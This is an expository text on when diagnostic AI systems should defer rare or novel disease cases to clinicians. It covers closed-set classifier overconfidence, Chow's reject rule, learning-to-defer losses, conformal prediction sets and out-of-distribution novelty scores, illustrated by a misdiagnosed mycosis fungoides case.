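# Rare and novel disease diagnosis as a test of when AI should defer

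## What makes an unfamiliar disease a test of deferral

An AI system defers when it declines to decide a case and passes it to a named alternative, such as a clinician, a specialist or a further test. Diagnostic software sometimes has to defer because no system learns every disease. Thousands of diseases are so rare that hospitals can collect only a few examples for training, and researchers are still discovering new ones. Patients with these diseases often look like patients with common ones. A good system would identify them and defer, while still answering the cases it can handle, because a system that deferred every case would make no diagnostic errors but would help nobody. Rare and new diseases are therefore a good test of whether an AI system defers when it should.

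A case from Brussels shows the difficulty. *The notch sign as a clue for the diagnosis* (Harkemanne, Secco and Baeck, 2024) describes a 48-year-old woman who came to a dermatology clinic after twelve years of an itchy red rash. Doctors had diagnosed atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema, and for years she had used steroid creams that never fully cleared it. Her scaly patches had sharp, notched edges, and she had lost hair from her scalp and eyebrows. Skin biopsies showed mycosis fungoides, the most common cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells in the skin. The disease repeatedly relapsed after treatment, and she died during chemotherapy.

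Doctors often make this mistake. The median time from first symptoms to a diagnosis of mycosis fungoides is three to four years, according to the clinical review *Mycosis Fungoides, Sézary Syndrome, and Cutaneous B‐Cell Lymphomas*, and many patients are misdiagnosed with eczema or psoriasis during those years.

### What a fixed list forces

Suppose a skin classifier had been given her photographs. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) describes a neural network that chooses among 26 common skin conditions. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), a Google study that used a subset of the same data, lists the conditions. The 26 include eczema, but cutaneous T-cell lymphoma is among 199 others that had too few cases to train on.

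A model of this kind is a closed-set classifier: it must spread all its probability over a fixed list. The network computes a score *z* for each condition, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*(condition *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*₂₆)]

The 26 results always add up to one, so the top condition gets at least 1/26, or about 4%. Only the differences between scores affect the results. If eczema scores 2 and every other condition scores −3, eczema gets 86%. It still gets 86% if it scores −8 and the others score −13, even though nothing on the list fits well. The network could not have picked lymphoma for the Brussels patient, though we can't tell from the formula which condition it would have picked.

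An unfamiliar disease does not reliably produce a flat spread of probabilities, so low confidence cannot be relied on as an alarm. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) tested an electronic nose, a gas sensor that identifies plant root diseases by their vapours, by leaving one pathogen out of training at a time and then presenting it. The network told the pathogens in its training set apart almost perfectly, but its confidence separated familiar from withheld pathogens with an AUROC of only 0.567. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The network was more confident on two of the withheld pathogens than on the familiar ones. OpenMax, which measures how far a sample lies from the typical members of each known class, reached 0.928 on the same task, so the network's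 internal activity carried a signal of novelty that the softmax confidence lost.

The problem is worse when an unfamiliar disease resembles a familiar one. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that when an unknown class overlaps with a known one in the features a network has learned, the network tends to classify it with unjustifiably high confidence. Lymphoma that looks like eczema is such a case.

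Engineers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution, or OOD. A chest X-ray fed to a skin classifier is far OOD because it is a different kind of image. A photograph of lymphoma is near OOD because it shows skin, taken with the same kind of camera, and only the disease is different. Roy and colleagues point out that most earlier dermatology work tested the easier, far kind, using blurred photographs or pictures of something other than skin.

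Deferral is easily confused with abstention, which means giving no answer or saying that none can be given. Deferral also passes the case to someone else. If the woman in Brussels had only been told "no diagnosis", she might have been left with the same steroid cream, whereas a referral for biopsy could have found the cancer.

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration can hold across a whole set of cases while failing badly for a few patients in that set. A closed-set classifier, which can only choose from a fixed list of diseases, is always wrong when the patient's disease is not on the list, however confident it is.

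### Four ways for a case to be unfamiliar

The system's response should depend on why the case is unfamiliar. Sometimes medicine has documented the disease well, but the training data contain few examples of it. Some of the 199 conditions that Roy and colleagues set aside had only one case. In earlier work they cite, rebalancing the training data or using methods designed for small samples did not help much with such conditions. A system that knows something about a scarce disease should probably still name it as a low-confidence possibility, since even that is a useful hint, and ask for the test that would settle the matter.

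A disease is novel to a model when the training data lack it, even if doctors know it well. *Domain-Adaptive Diagnosis of Lewy Body Disease with Transferability Aware Transformer* (2025) uses a dataset with labels for healthy people, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease, but not for Lewy body disease, another cause of dementia. Three of the models it compares can choose only from a fixed set of labels, so they cannot output Lewy body disease. The paper proposes training a classifier to distinguish "healthy" from "mild impairment" and labeling a patient as a Lewy body case when the two probabilities are nearly equal. This works only if one already knows which disease is missing, and it seems likely to misdiagnose people who are on the border between healthy and mildly impaired. In ordinary use, the system would do better to report that none of its options fits and pass the patient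 to a doctor who knows more diseases.

Some patients have diseases that nobody has identified yet. VEXAS syndrome, an inflammatory illness that mostly affects older men, is caused by a mutation that arises in blood cells late in life. *Autoimmunity and Autoinflammation* recounts that it was first described in 2020, after researchers had sequenced the genes of 2,560 patients. It had gone unrecognized even though it is not extremely rare; *Clinical, Histopathological and Molecular Spectrum of Cutaneous Lesions* gives an estimate of about 1 in 13,591 adults. Of the first 25 patients, 15 met the formal criteria for relapsing polychondritis, an inflammation of cartilage, according to *Vasculitis associated with VEXAS syndrome*. *Unveiling the clinical spectrum of relapsing polychondritis* notes that doctors often recorded VEXAS as relapsing polychondritis that resisted treatment. In 2019, a patient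 referred to an excellent specialist could well have received that wrong diagnosis. The helpful response would have been to flag what did not fit and send the patient to people who study undiagnosed illness. Such cases will continue to appear, since researchers discover some 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year, by an estimate cited in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

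Finally, the disease may be familiar, but the record may lack the evidence needed to diagnose it. Mycosis fungoides cannot be confirmed from a photograph and usually requires a biopsy, often several. Steroid creams given for a mistaken diagnosis can also hide the disease by clearing the cancerous cells from the skin for two to four weeks. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of missing evidence on DeepRare, a diagnostic system built on language models. On 168 hospital cases, it ranked the correct disease first 39.9% of the time from symptoms alone and 69.1% of the time with the patient's genetic data as well. More training on symptoms would not have replaced the genetic test. The system needs to request the test, and a second doctor with the same incomplete record may do no better.

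Which of these situations applies depends on both the patient and the system. The Brussels patient's disease was novel for a classifier with 26 conditions and scarce for a system trained on a handful of lymphoma photographs. Before her biopsy, either system would also have lacked the evidence needed to settle the diagnosis.

### How many patients this concerns

The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than 1 person in 2,000. The American definition is fewer than 200,000 people in the country, which was somewhat looser, at about 1 in 1,160, when Congress adopted it in 1983. Cutaneous T-cell lymphoma meets both definitions, with 25,000 to 50,000 Americans living with it according to *Role of Neutrophil-to-Lymphocyte Ratio (NLR) in Patients with Mycosis Fungoides*.

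Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, added up the figures in Orphanet, a European database that lists 6,172 rare diseases. They estimate that 3.5% to 5.9% of people have one at any given time, or 263 to 446 million worldwide. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out rare infections, poisonings and cancers, and so patients like the woman in Brussels. It also leaves out many other rare diseases that had no usable data.

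Patients are spread very unevenly over these diseases. About 85% of the diseases in the analysis affect fewer than one person in a million, while 149 diseases account for roughly 80% of the patients. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* uses the same database and finds 98% of that country's patients among 404 diseases. Collecting training examples for a few hundred diseases seems feasible and would cover most people with a rare disease. Examples of the thousands of other diseases will stay scarce whatever anyone does, and deferral matters most for those diseases.

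Many diseases are each infrequent in a clinic but together make up a sizeable share of cases. This long tail includes more than the diseases legally defined as rare. In the teledermatology data behind the 26-condition classifier, about 20% of cases fell outside the 26 conditions. These included shingles, scabies and rosacea, which aren't considered rare but had few examples in the dataset.

The usual harm to patients is delay. *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,507 people in Europe who had a confirmed rare disease, or their relatives. Diagnosis took 4.7 years on average from the first symptoms. The median was only about nine months, because the quarter who waited five years or more pulled the average up. Most of the delay came after the first contact with a health professional. About 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis,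 a category that includes doctors dismissing the symptoms or calling them psychological. Those patients waited 5.6 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for the rest, though diseases that are harder to diagnose presumably cause both the errors and the waiting. A Chinese survey in *How Do Patients and Doctors Perceive Medical Services for Rare Diseases Differently* found that 65.5% of patients had first received a wrong diagnosis, and *ZebraMap* cites an Australian figure of 27% for children. All these surveys cover people who were eventually diagnosed. Many patients never get a timely or adequate diagnosis, as the World Health Assembly's 2025 resolution on rare diseases, *Enfermedades raras*, acknowledges.

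### Why average accuracy misses the problem

The 26-condition system ranked the correct condition first in 67% of cases, against 63% for dermatologists and 45% for primary care physicians. Those figures cover only patients who had one of the 26 conditions. Out of 100 patients from the full stream, about 80 have a listed condition, and the system gets about 54 of them right. It gets none of the other 20 right because it can't name a condition outside its list.

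One version of the system might diagnose all 20 of those patients with eczema with high confidence, while another refers all 20 to a dermatologist. Both versions have the same accuracy, 54 correct diagnoses out of 100, because accuracy includes no credit for a good referral and no extra penalty for a confident error. Formal rules for deferring assign separate values to these outcomes.

Average accuracy also hides each kind of unfamiliar case in a different way. A system can misdiagnose every case of a disease that makes up one case in a thousand, lowering its accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Test sets for closed-set classifiers commonly leave out novel diseases because the model cannot get them right. When a disease is unknown to medicine, the answer key has the wrong name, and a system that repeats that name scores a point. Cases with too little evidence may never reach the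 test. When Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with physicians, they began with 200 hospital cases and excluded 37 that the physicians judged too thin to diagnose, leaving 163. This is reasonable for comparing diagnostic skill, but it removed the cases where the best response was to ask for more information.

### How good a test bed diagnosis is

Diagnosis is a useful setting for studying deferral because a biopsy, a genetic test or the course of the illness often reveals the correct answer later, and researchers can then check whether the system should have answered. The system can also defer to specialists. In the European survey, patients whose doctors referred them to a specialised centre waited 4.3 years on average for a diagnosis, compared with 5.4 years for the others. The difference is modest and the groups may not be comparable, but it is consistent with referral speeding up diagnosis.

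Deferring to a human, however, helps only if that person knows more than the AI or can order a test that would settle the diagnosis. For twelve years, handing the Brussels patient back to her own doctors would have produced "atopic dermatitis" again. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* (2025) was meant to compare the models with physicians on 121 rare diseases, but the researchers dropped the comparison because most of the diseases lay outside the clinicians' expertise. The study had only 11 clinicians, chosen partly for convenience, so this is weak evidence about specialists. But DeepRare also outperformed physicians with at least ten years of practice in rare diseases, who ranked the right disease first in just 54.6% of the comparison cases when working from lists of symptoms with search engines allowed.

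The answer key can be wrong as well. Roy and colleagues took their correct answers from the pooled opinions of dermatologists, so an early lymphoma that looked like eczema to the panel would have been labelled eczema. In *Cutaneous T‐cell lymphomas and dupilumab for atopic dermatitis*, Amatore, Neildez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 547 patients, nearly all diagnosed with cutaneous T-cell lymphoma after starting dupilumab, an eczema drug that may unmask or worsen a lymphoma already present. Skin biopsies taken before the drug were re-examined for 33 of these patients, and five showed lymphoma. Doctors already had reason to look again at these patients, so the error rate among ordinary eczema biopsies is surely much lower. Still, a system that had flagged those five samples originally would have been marked wrong.

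## The theory of when to answer and when to hand over

The oldest formal rule for deferring assigns one penalty to an error and another to a deferral. C. K. Chow published it in 1970, in work on pattern recognition, and most later theory builds on it.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct diagnosis costs nothing, a wrong one costs 10 and a deferral costs 2. The units could be money, weeks of delay or anything else that makes the outcomes comparable. If the system's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering costs 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, while deferring always costs 2. Answering is cheaper when

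10 × (1 − *p*) < 2, which means *p* > 0.8.

The system should answer only if *p*, the probability that its answer is correct, is greater than 1 − (loss from deferring ÷ loss from an error). Halving the loss from deferring raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. If the two losses were equal, the system should always answer, since even a poor guess is sometimes right.

To apply the rule, the system only has to determine whether the true probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

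Some errors are much worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a rule that works for any set of losses. The system should find the answer with the lowest expected loss and give it if that loss is below the loss from deferring. Suppose a rash has an 85% chance of being eczema and a 15% chance of being lymphoma. Calling a lymphoma eczema has a loss of 50, the opposite error has a loss of 10, and deferring has a loss of 2. The expected loss is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 for answering "eczema" and 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 for answering "lymphoma". The system should therefore defer, even though an 85% chance of eczema would be enough to answer if both errors had a loss of 10. It should answer "eczema" only when the chance of lymphoma is below 4%.

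All of this assumes that the system's probability estimates are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and deferrals when the estimates are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can help when a classifier is overconfident about some known diseases and not others, but they cannot help with a disease that has no class.

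### Confidence from an incomplete list

A closed-set classifier estimates the chance of each disease assuming that the patient has one of the diseases on its list. Suppose it gives eczema 0.95, but there is a 30% chance that the patient's disease is unlisted. The chance that "eczema" is right is then 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. Answering has an expected loss of 3.35 and deferring has a loss of 2, so the system should defer, even though 0.95 is well above the threshold. With a confidence of 0.95, it should answer only if the chance of an unlisted disease is below about 16%.

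*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where a system declines a case because it cannot tell the known classes apart, from novelty rejection, where it declines because the case is too unlike its training data. An ordinary neural network classifier learns how the label depends on the image, but not which images are common and which are strange. Its output therefore supports ambiguity rejection but gives little basis for novelty rejection.

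The output can even point the wrong way. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, trace this to the step that makes the probabilities add up to one. If *u* is the chance of an unlisted disease, an ideal closed-set classifier reports

confidence = true probability ÷ (1 − *u*).

A patient's true chances might be 68% lymphoma, 30% eczema and 2% psoriasis. If lymphoma is not on the list of possible diagnoses, eczema gets a confidence of 0.30 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.94. For the same true chance of eczema, confidence in eczema rises as the missing disease becomes more likely. Narasimhan and colleagues also describe a case in which every listed disease is equally likely. With 26 listed diseases, each gets 1/26 whether the chance of an unlisted disease is 1% or 99%, so no confidence threshold could separate a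 patient with the 1% chance from one with the 99% chance.

To correct for this and still be useful, the system needs an estimate of novelty that differs from one patient to the next. A correction based on the average would make it defer every patient. In the teledermatology data, about 20% of cases fell outside the 26 conditions, and multiplying every confidence by 0.8 to account for them would leave no case above the threshold of 0.8.

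### Risk and coverage

Hospitals often cannot measure the harm of an error and the burden of a referral in the same units. But they may know that the dermatology clinic has room for a fifth of the patients, or that they will tolerate errors in at most 5% of the answers. Franc, Prusa and Voracek express such limits in terms of coverage, the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. A hospital can fix the coverage and minimise the selective risk, or cap the selective risk and maximise the coverage. The researchers prove that either way the best policy has the same form as Chow's rule, which is to answer when the expected error is below some threshold.

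A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. If the confidence score is good, the risk falls quickly as the system hands over its least certain cases. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so a smaller area is better.

Of 100 patients from the full teledermatology stream, the 26-condition system gets 54 right. It is wrong about 26 patients with listed conditions and all 20 with unlisted ones.

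| Cases the system defers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 46% |
| 20 chosen at random | 80% | about 46% |
| The 20 with unlisted conditions | 80% | 32.5% |
| 20 of its 26 errors on listed conditions | 80% | 32.5% |
| All 46 errors | 54% | 0% |

A policy that hands over every patient with an unlisted condition and one that confidently misdiagnoses all of them both reach 32.5%. The curve shows how many errors occur but not why, so a system can have a good curve while missing every novel disease. If the test set contains only listed conditions, the curve does not measure how the system handles novel ones.

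The curve depends only on how the score ranks the cases. Multiplying every confidence score by 0.8 leaves the ranking unchanged, so the curve stays the same and only the threshold has to move. An estimate of novelty can improve the curve only if it changes that ranking.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every deferral, as if the person who takes over were equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption. They give the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment and a doctor who is even worse at it. If the model handed over those cases because it was unsure, more patients would get the wrong diagnosis. They proposed learning to defer, which trains the model and its hand-over rule together, using data on how often the human is right, and judges the result by how well the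 model and human perform together. The older approach is the special case in which the human has the same expected loss on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form that most later papers use. A classifier *h* names a disease, and a rejector *r* outputs 0 to answer or 1 to defer. The true disease is *y* and the expert's diagnosis is *m*. The joint loss is

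*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

Here E is the average over patients, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's errors on the cases the system hands over.

The best rule follows by looking at one patient at a time. Keeping the case risks an error by the classifier, and deferring risks an error by the expert, so the system should defer when

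P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ the highest P(disease | *x*).

The rule can also include a fee for consulting the expert. If an error costs 10 and the fee is 2, the system should defer when the expert's chance of being right is at least 0.2 higher than the model's. If the expert is always right, the model should keep a case only when its own chance of being right exceeds 0.8, which is again Chow's threshold.

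Neural networks learn by small adjustments that gradually reduce a loss, and the joint loss does not allow this because it jumps between 0 and 1 and is flat everywhere else. Mozannar and Sontag therefore replace it with a smooth stand-in, called a surrogate loss. They add one output to the network, "defer", so a 26-condition classifier gets 27 outputs, and softmax converts the scores into shares *q* that add up to one. The loss for one training case is

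−log *q*(true disease) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *q*(defer)

The term with the true disease is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier. It applies to every case and gets smaller as the network gives a larger share to the correct disease. The "defer" term applies only when the expert was right, and it gets smaller as the network gives a larger share to deferring. In those cases the two terms compete, because the shares must add up to one. When the expert was wrong, only the disease term remains, and training lowers the "defer" share along with the shares of the wrong diseases.

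Over many similar patients, these pushes balance out. If *e* is the expert's chance of being right and *p*ₖ is the chance of disease *k*, the average loss is lowest at

*q*(*k*) = *p*ₖ / (1 + *e*) and *q*(defer) = *e* / (1 + *e*).

The shares for "defer" and for each disease have the same denominator, so "defer" gets the largest share exactly when the expert's chance of being right, *e*, is larger than the probability *p*ₖ of every disease, which is the optimal rule. For example, if eczema has a 60% chance and the expert is right 75% of the time, eczema gets 0.34 and "defer" gets 0.43, so the system defers.

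Mozannar and Sontag prove in general that whatever minimises the average surrogate loss also minimises the joint loss, a property statisticians call consistency. Consistency concerns the best of all possible functions, so it guarantees less for a particular network trained on limited data, though it does rule out some bad behaviour. They also adapted an earlier loss by Madras and colleagues to many classes. The adapted loss was not consistent, and in a test on everyday images the system trained with it learned never to defer.

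Training the classifier and the rejector together can be more accurate than training a classifier, separately estimating the expert's accuracy and comparing the two. A small network cannot do well on every case, and joint training lets it specialise in those the expert finds hard. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who recognised five of ten image classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training gave an overall accuracy of 70.12%, against 62.33% for the separate approach. They attributed part of the gain to needing one network instead of two, so the advantage may shrink with more data.

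The surrogate can give impossible estimates of how often the expert is right, which matters to anyone who wants to check the system. The formula for *q*(defer) implies that *e* = *q*(defer) / (1 − *q*(defer)), which exceeds 1 whenever the network gives "defer" a probability above one half. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) found such values for 39.4% of test images in a standard benchmark. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to the loss's symmetric structure and proposed an asymmetric version that is consistent and gives valid probabilities.

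### What goes wrong with rare diseases

Learning to defer needs training cases that record both the expert's diagnosis and the true disease. If a disease makes up one case in 100,000, a dataset of 10,000 consultations will probably not contain it. Even if it appeared three times and the expert was right once, a 95% confidence interval for the expert's accuracy on that disease would run from about 1% to 91%.

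With no cases at all, the network has to estimate the expert's accuracy from diseases that look similar. For a lymphoma that resembles eczema, its estimate would be close to the expert's accuracy on eczema. The doctors who treated the woman in Brussels were presumably good at recognising ordinary eczema, so a system trained on their records might have rated them likely to be right and sent her back to them.

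Mozannar and Sontag consider a shortage of expert data. They train a second model on the cases the expert has labelled and use it to predict where the expert would err on the rest. In their experiment, the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same ten classes. The method could plausibly fill in missing expert opinions on a common disease such as eczema, but it has no examples to learn from for a disease that appears in neither group.

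An expert's accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's method feeds the expert's recent correct and incorrect answers into the deferral rule so that the rule can adapt during the day. It works best if someone soon finds out whether the expert was right, but for a rare disease that can take years.

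There is also some direct evidence that learned rules become erratic on unfamiliar inputs. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that, on blurred and noisy images, lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes led one method to defer *fewer* cases.

Even with perfect estimates, choosing between one model and one expert can be too narrow. Suppose the model has a 15% chance of being right about an unusual patient and the available generalist has a 10% chance. The optimal two-way rule keeps the case with the model because it only compares the two options, even though both are likely to be wrong. Chow's rule would defer, but only because it sets the penalty for deferral at 2. If an error carries a penalty of 10 and the generalist is wrong 90% of the time, the expected penalty for deferring is actually at least 9. A specialist or a further test might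 do far better, but neither is among the options.

### Prediction sets and their guarantee

A system can also hedge by giving several diagnoses instead of one. Conformal prediction returns sets of answers that include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard procedure and where it fails.

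In an example with 999 calibration cases, which are diagnosed cases not used in training, each case gets a score for how badly the correct diagnosis fitted, such as one minus the probability the classifier gave it. The 900th smallest score becomes the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.93, the set for a new patient includes every disease with a score of at most 0.93, which means a probability of at least 7%. The set may contain one disease for an easy case and five for a hard one.

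The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new patient resembles the calibration cases, the score of the patient's true disease is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked together, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor classifier will tend to produce large sets.

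"Resembles" here means that the cases are exchangeable, so shuffling the new patient in with the old ones would make no statistical difference. An epidemic breaks this assumption, and so does moving the software from a family practice to a cancer centre. Statisticians also call the share of sets that contain the truth "coverage", but this differs from the coverage on a risk-coverage curve.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is only an average over all patients. Suppose one disease affects 2% of patients and the sets never include it. If the sets include the correct diagnosis for 91.8% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 0.98 × 0.918 ≈ 0.90. Among 1,000 patients, the sets would miss the correct diagnosis for about 100, including all 20 with the rare disease, and an auditor who checked only the overall rate would not notice the problem.

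One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each disease, but that takes many examples of each. A 90% guarantee for a disease requires at least nine calibration cases of it. With eight or fewer, the procedure has no finite threshold, so it must put the disease in every patient's set. Doing this for thousands of rare diseases would make the sets useless. Xie and colleagues mention a compromise that groups similar classes together, which weakens the guarantee for each class.

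A standard prediction set also cannot contain a disease that is missing from the label list. If engineers calibrated the 26-condition system on listed conditions and then used it on all patients, the sets would contain the correct diagnosis for about 90% of the 80% of patients with a listed condition, or 72% of all patients. A doctor might well mistake some of the misses for certainty, since a lymphoma that resembles eczema could produce a set containing only eczema.

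Exchangeability does not prevent this, because the patients can all come from the same unchanging population and the next one may still have a disease that no earlier patient had. Xie and colleagues prove that the standard method's coverage can fall by as much as the probability of that event. They propose estimating this probability by dividing the number of diseases that appear exactly once in the records by the number of cases, a method that goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 60 diseases appear once among 2,000 patients, the next patient has about a 3% chance of having a disease not yet in the records.

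Their procedure then tests whether a new case could have an unseen disease. If it cannot rule that out, it adds a "joker" to the set, a symbol for all unseen diseases. A joker would be a natural trigger for deferral. The simple count gives every patient the same chance of having an unseen disease, so they also develop a version of the test that uses each patient's features.

### Estimating novelty and choosing a destination

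The best rule for deciding whether to answer needs a measure of novelty alongside confidence. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, study a system that receives both known and novel cases. They prove that an optimal system ranks each case by

*s*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *w* · *g*(*x*)

and answers only if *s*(*x*) is below a threshold. Here *r*(*x*) is the expected error if the disease is a known one. The ratio *g*(*x*) compares how likely such a case is among novel diseases with how likely it is among known ones, and the weight *w* reflects how bad it is to answer a novel case. Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule of the same form. A patient who looks like textbook eczema has a small *r*, but the system should still defer if that appearance is much more common among unlisted diseases.

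Estimating *g* is the hard part. Franc, Paplham and Prusa prove that no method can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from known diseases alone, unless it assumes something about the data. For example, two hospitals could have identical training data, but the novel disease might look like eczema at one and psoriasis at the other. The hospitals would need different rules, and the training data wouldn't show which rule each one needs.

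This result covers the worst case, and the problem may be easier in practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves similar impossibility theorems, but finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practical settings. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which does not require one sample size to be enough for every possible problem.

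A hospital can also collect more informative data. Franc, Paplham and Prusa suggest recording the cases that arrive once the system is in use, without labelling them with diagnoses, and training a second classifier to tell them from the original training cases. Cases of a kind that is more common in the new recordings than in the training data are probably novel, and the second classifier's output gives an estimate of *g*. This should work well when many cases are novel, as with the 20% of skin cases outside the 26 conditions. A disease that appears once in a million cases would almost never be in the recordings, so I don't expect the method to catch it unless it looks like other novel diseases.

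A high novelty score is a reason not to answer, but it does not determine where the patient should go. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends learning to defer to several experts, each with a separate cost. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, also let the system choose what extra information to buy for the expert. The best choice minimises the expected loss from an error plus all the fees. The table applies their rule to the unusual patient whom the model would diagnose correctly 15% of the time. The loss from an error is 10, and the fees are 1 for the specialist and 2 for a biopsy. The accuracies are invented.

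| Option | Chance of being right | Expected error cost | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 15% | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Generalist | 10% | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Generalist with biopsy | 20% | 8.0 | 2 | 10.0 |
| Specialist | 40% | 6.0 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Specialist with biopsy | 85% | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

If only the model and the generalist are available, the model keeps the case at a cost of 8.5. Adding the specialist and the biopsy lowers the cost to 4.5. The biopsy has a fee of 2 and lowers the expected error cost by 4.5 for the specialist but only 1 for the generalist, so it is worth ordering only if the specialist will read it. The system therefore has to choose the test and the reader together.

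A system that can hand a case to several experts must estimate the accuracy of each one. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates each expert's accuracy separately from the disease probabilities. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal sets to find the expert best suited to an ambiguous case, and reduces the number of expert labels needed by up to 91.3%. Both methods still require some record of how each expert performs, which doesn't exist for a disease that none of them has seen.

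Someone would have to estimate those accuracies by judgment, but rough figures may be enough. Sending the patient to the specialist with a biopsy remains the best option in the table as long as that combination is right more than 60% of the time. A hospital unsure whether the true figure was 70% or 95% would therefore make the same referral either way.

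## Experiments that withhold diseases from image and tissue classifiers

Testing a novelty score requires patients whose disease the system has never learned. Cases of diseases unknown to medicine are hard to collect, so researchers usually withhold known diseases instead. They remove every case of certain diseases from a collection of diagnosed cases and train a classifier on the rest. They then test it on a mixture of familiar and withheld diseases and compute a novelty score for each patient. If the withheld cases reliably score higher, the system could defer whenever a score exceeds a threshold.

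A classifier without a good novelty score can make many confident errors. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) cites a network trained to distinguish two types of lung cancer. When researchers gave it slides of other cancers, it confidently assigned 21.5% of them to one of the two types.

### Ways to score unfamiliarity

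The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence in its top answer. The system treats a case as unfamiliar if that confidence is low. This requires no extra computation, but it has the weaknesses described earlier.

Other scores use the network's features, the numbers it computes from an image just before it scores the diseases. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new case lies from the average case of each known disease, relative to how much those cases vary. For a case with features *x* and a disease with average *m*, it is

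*d* = √[(*x* − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*)]

where *C* records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, this is just the number of standard deviations. If eczema cases average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a case at 16 has a distance of 3. The novelty score is the distance to the closest disease.

This works best if the cases of each disease form one compact cluster around their average. If psoriasis of the scalp and psoriasis of the elbows form two separate clusters, their average lies in the empty space between them, and a new disease that fell there would look like typical psoriasis. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring the distance to the most similar training cases, such as the closest five, none of which lie in that space.

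Outlier exposure instead trains the network on examples from outside the known classes so that it learns to flag others. Researchers can train it to spread its probability evenly over the known diseases for such examples, or give it an extra output for "none of these", called a reject bucket.

Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2023) compared these approaches on eye scans in *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*. They trained a network to recognise healthy retinas and three forms of age-related macular degeneration. The near-OOD test used scans of three other retinal diseases, and the far-OOD test used ordinary photographs of the back of the eye. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, so guessing scores 50%.

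| Novelty score | Other retinal diseases | Another kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 69.1% | 61.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 65.6% | 89.4% |
| Cosine distance | 85.1% | 99.4% |
| Reject bucket | 93.5% | 67.1% |

Cosine distance compares the direction of a case's features with the average direction for each known disease. It did much better than softmax confidence on the same network. This suggests that the network's final output loses information about novelty, as it did in the electronic nose.

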